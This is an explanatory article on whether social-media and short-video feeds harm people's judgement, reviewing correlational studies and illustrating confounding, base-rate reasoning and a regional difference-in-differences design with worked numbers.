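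The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that a replication with studies up to March 2024 reached similar conclusions. Of the outcomes it describes, political knowledge is the closest to judging facts. Users of digital media tended to know more about politics, although some studies found no difference or found that they knew less. Oswald said researchers still needed to answer the question "What causes what?"

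Short-video use has a clearer link with poorer thinking skills. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined studies of short-video use on services such as TikTok. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, it covered 71 studies with 98,299 participants and found a moderate correlation between heavier use and poorer cognition. Psychologists commonly call a correlation of around 0.3 moderate, which would mean that use accounts statistically for about 9% of the differences in cognition between people.

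The strongest links were with attention and self-control, which are different from the ability to judge probability. Time spent watching was only weakly linked with cognition, while scores on addiction questionnaires were linked with it much more strongly. But asking people whether they find it hard to stop watching partly measures their self-control, so their answers would correlate with tests of self-control even if the videos did no harm.

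According to the medical news site esanum, many of the studies measured use and cognition at the same time, so they can't show which came first. In such studies, heavy users of a feed may overestimate a risk more often than other people even if the feed has no effect on anyone. Suppose this is true of a feed, and 200 of 1,000 people are anxious. Of the anxious people, 60% are heavy users and 70% overestimate the risk, compared with 30% and 40% of the others.

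| | Anxious people | Others | Total who overestimate the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 120 | 240 | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Light users | 80 | 560 | 280 of 640 (44%) |

A survey would find that heavy users were 6 percentage points more likely to overestimate the risk, although the feed caused none of the difference. Comparing people with similar levels of anxiety would remove the gap in this example. In practice, researchers would also have to account for every other trait that leads people both to scroll and to worry. Following the same people over time would help by showing whether worry tends to change before or after use does.

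### What evidence of a lost ability would look like

A better survey would follow the same people for several years, record what their feeds showed them with their permission, and test their judgement every year. The test could include problems that supply all the necessary figures, such as this one about an invented factory:

*Ten of every 1,000 lamps are faulty. A machine flags nine of the ten faulty lamps, but also 99 of the 990 good ones. What is the chance that a flagged lamp is faulty?*

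The machine flags 108 lamps, of which nine are faulty, so a flagged lamp has about an 8% chance of being faulty. Someone who ignores the base rate might say 90%.

People would also state their confidence in each answer. If people became more overconfident after they began to see more engagement-ranked posts, while overconfidence stayed the same in similar people whose feeds had not changed, that would suggest the first group's calibration had got worse.

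Even then, some other event might have changed both people's feeds and their judgement. Researchers could address this if a platform introduced a new ranking in different regions at different times. Suppose region A gets it in January and region B in July. Between January and July, the share of people who solve such problems falls from 40% to 36% in region A and from 41% to 40% in region B. The estimated effect of the new ranking is the difference between the two changes:

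(36 − 40) − (40 − 41) = −3 percentage points

If scores in region B then fell by a similar amount after July, a national event would be unlikely to explain both falls. Because everyone in a region would get the new ranking, the estimate would also include much of the effect of posters adapting to it, something trials on scattered individuals miss. The regions would have to be fairly separate, preferably with different languages, since posts written to suit the new ranking in one region could otherwise reach people in the other.
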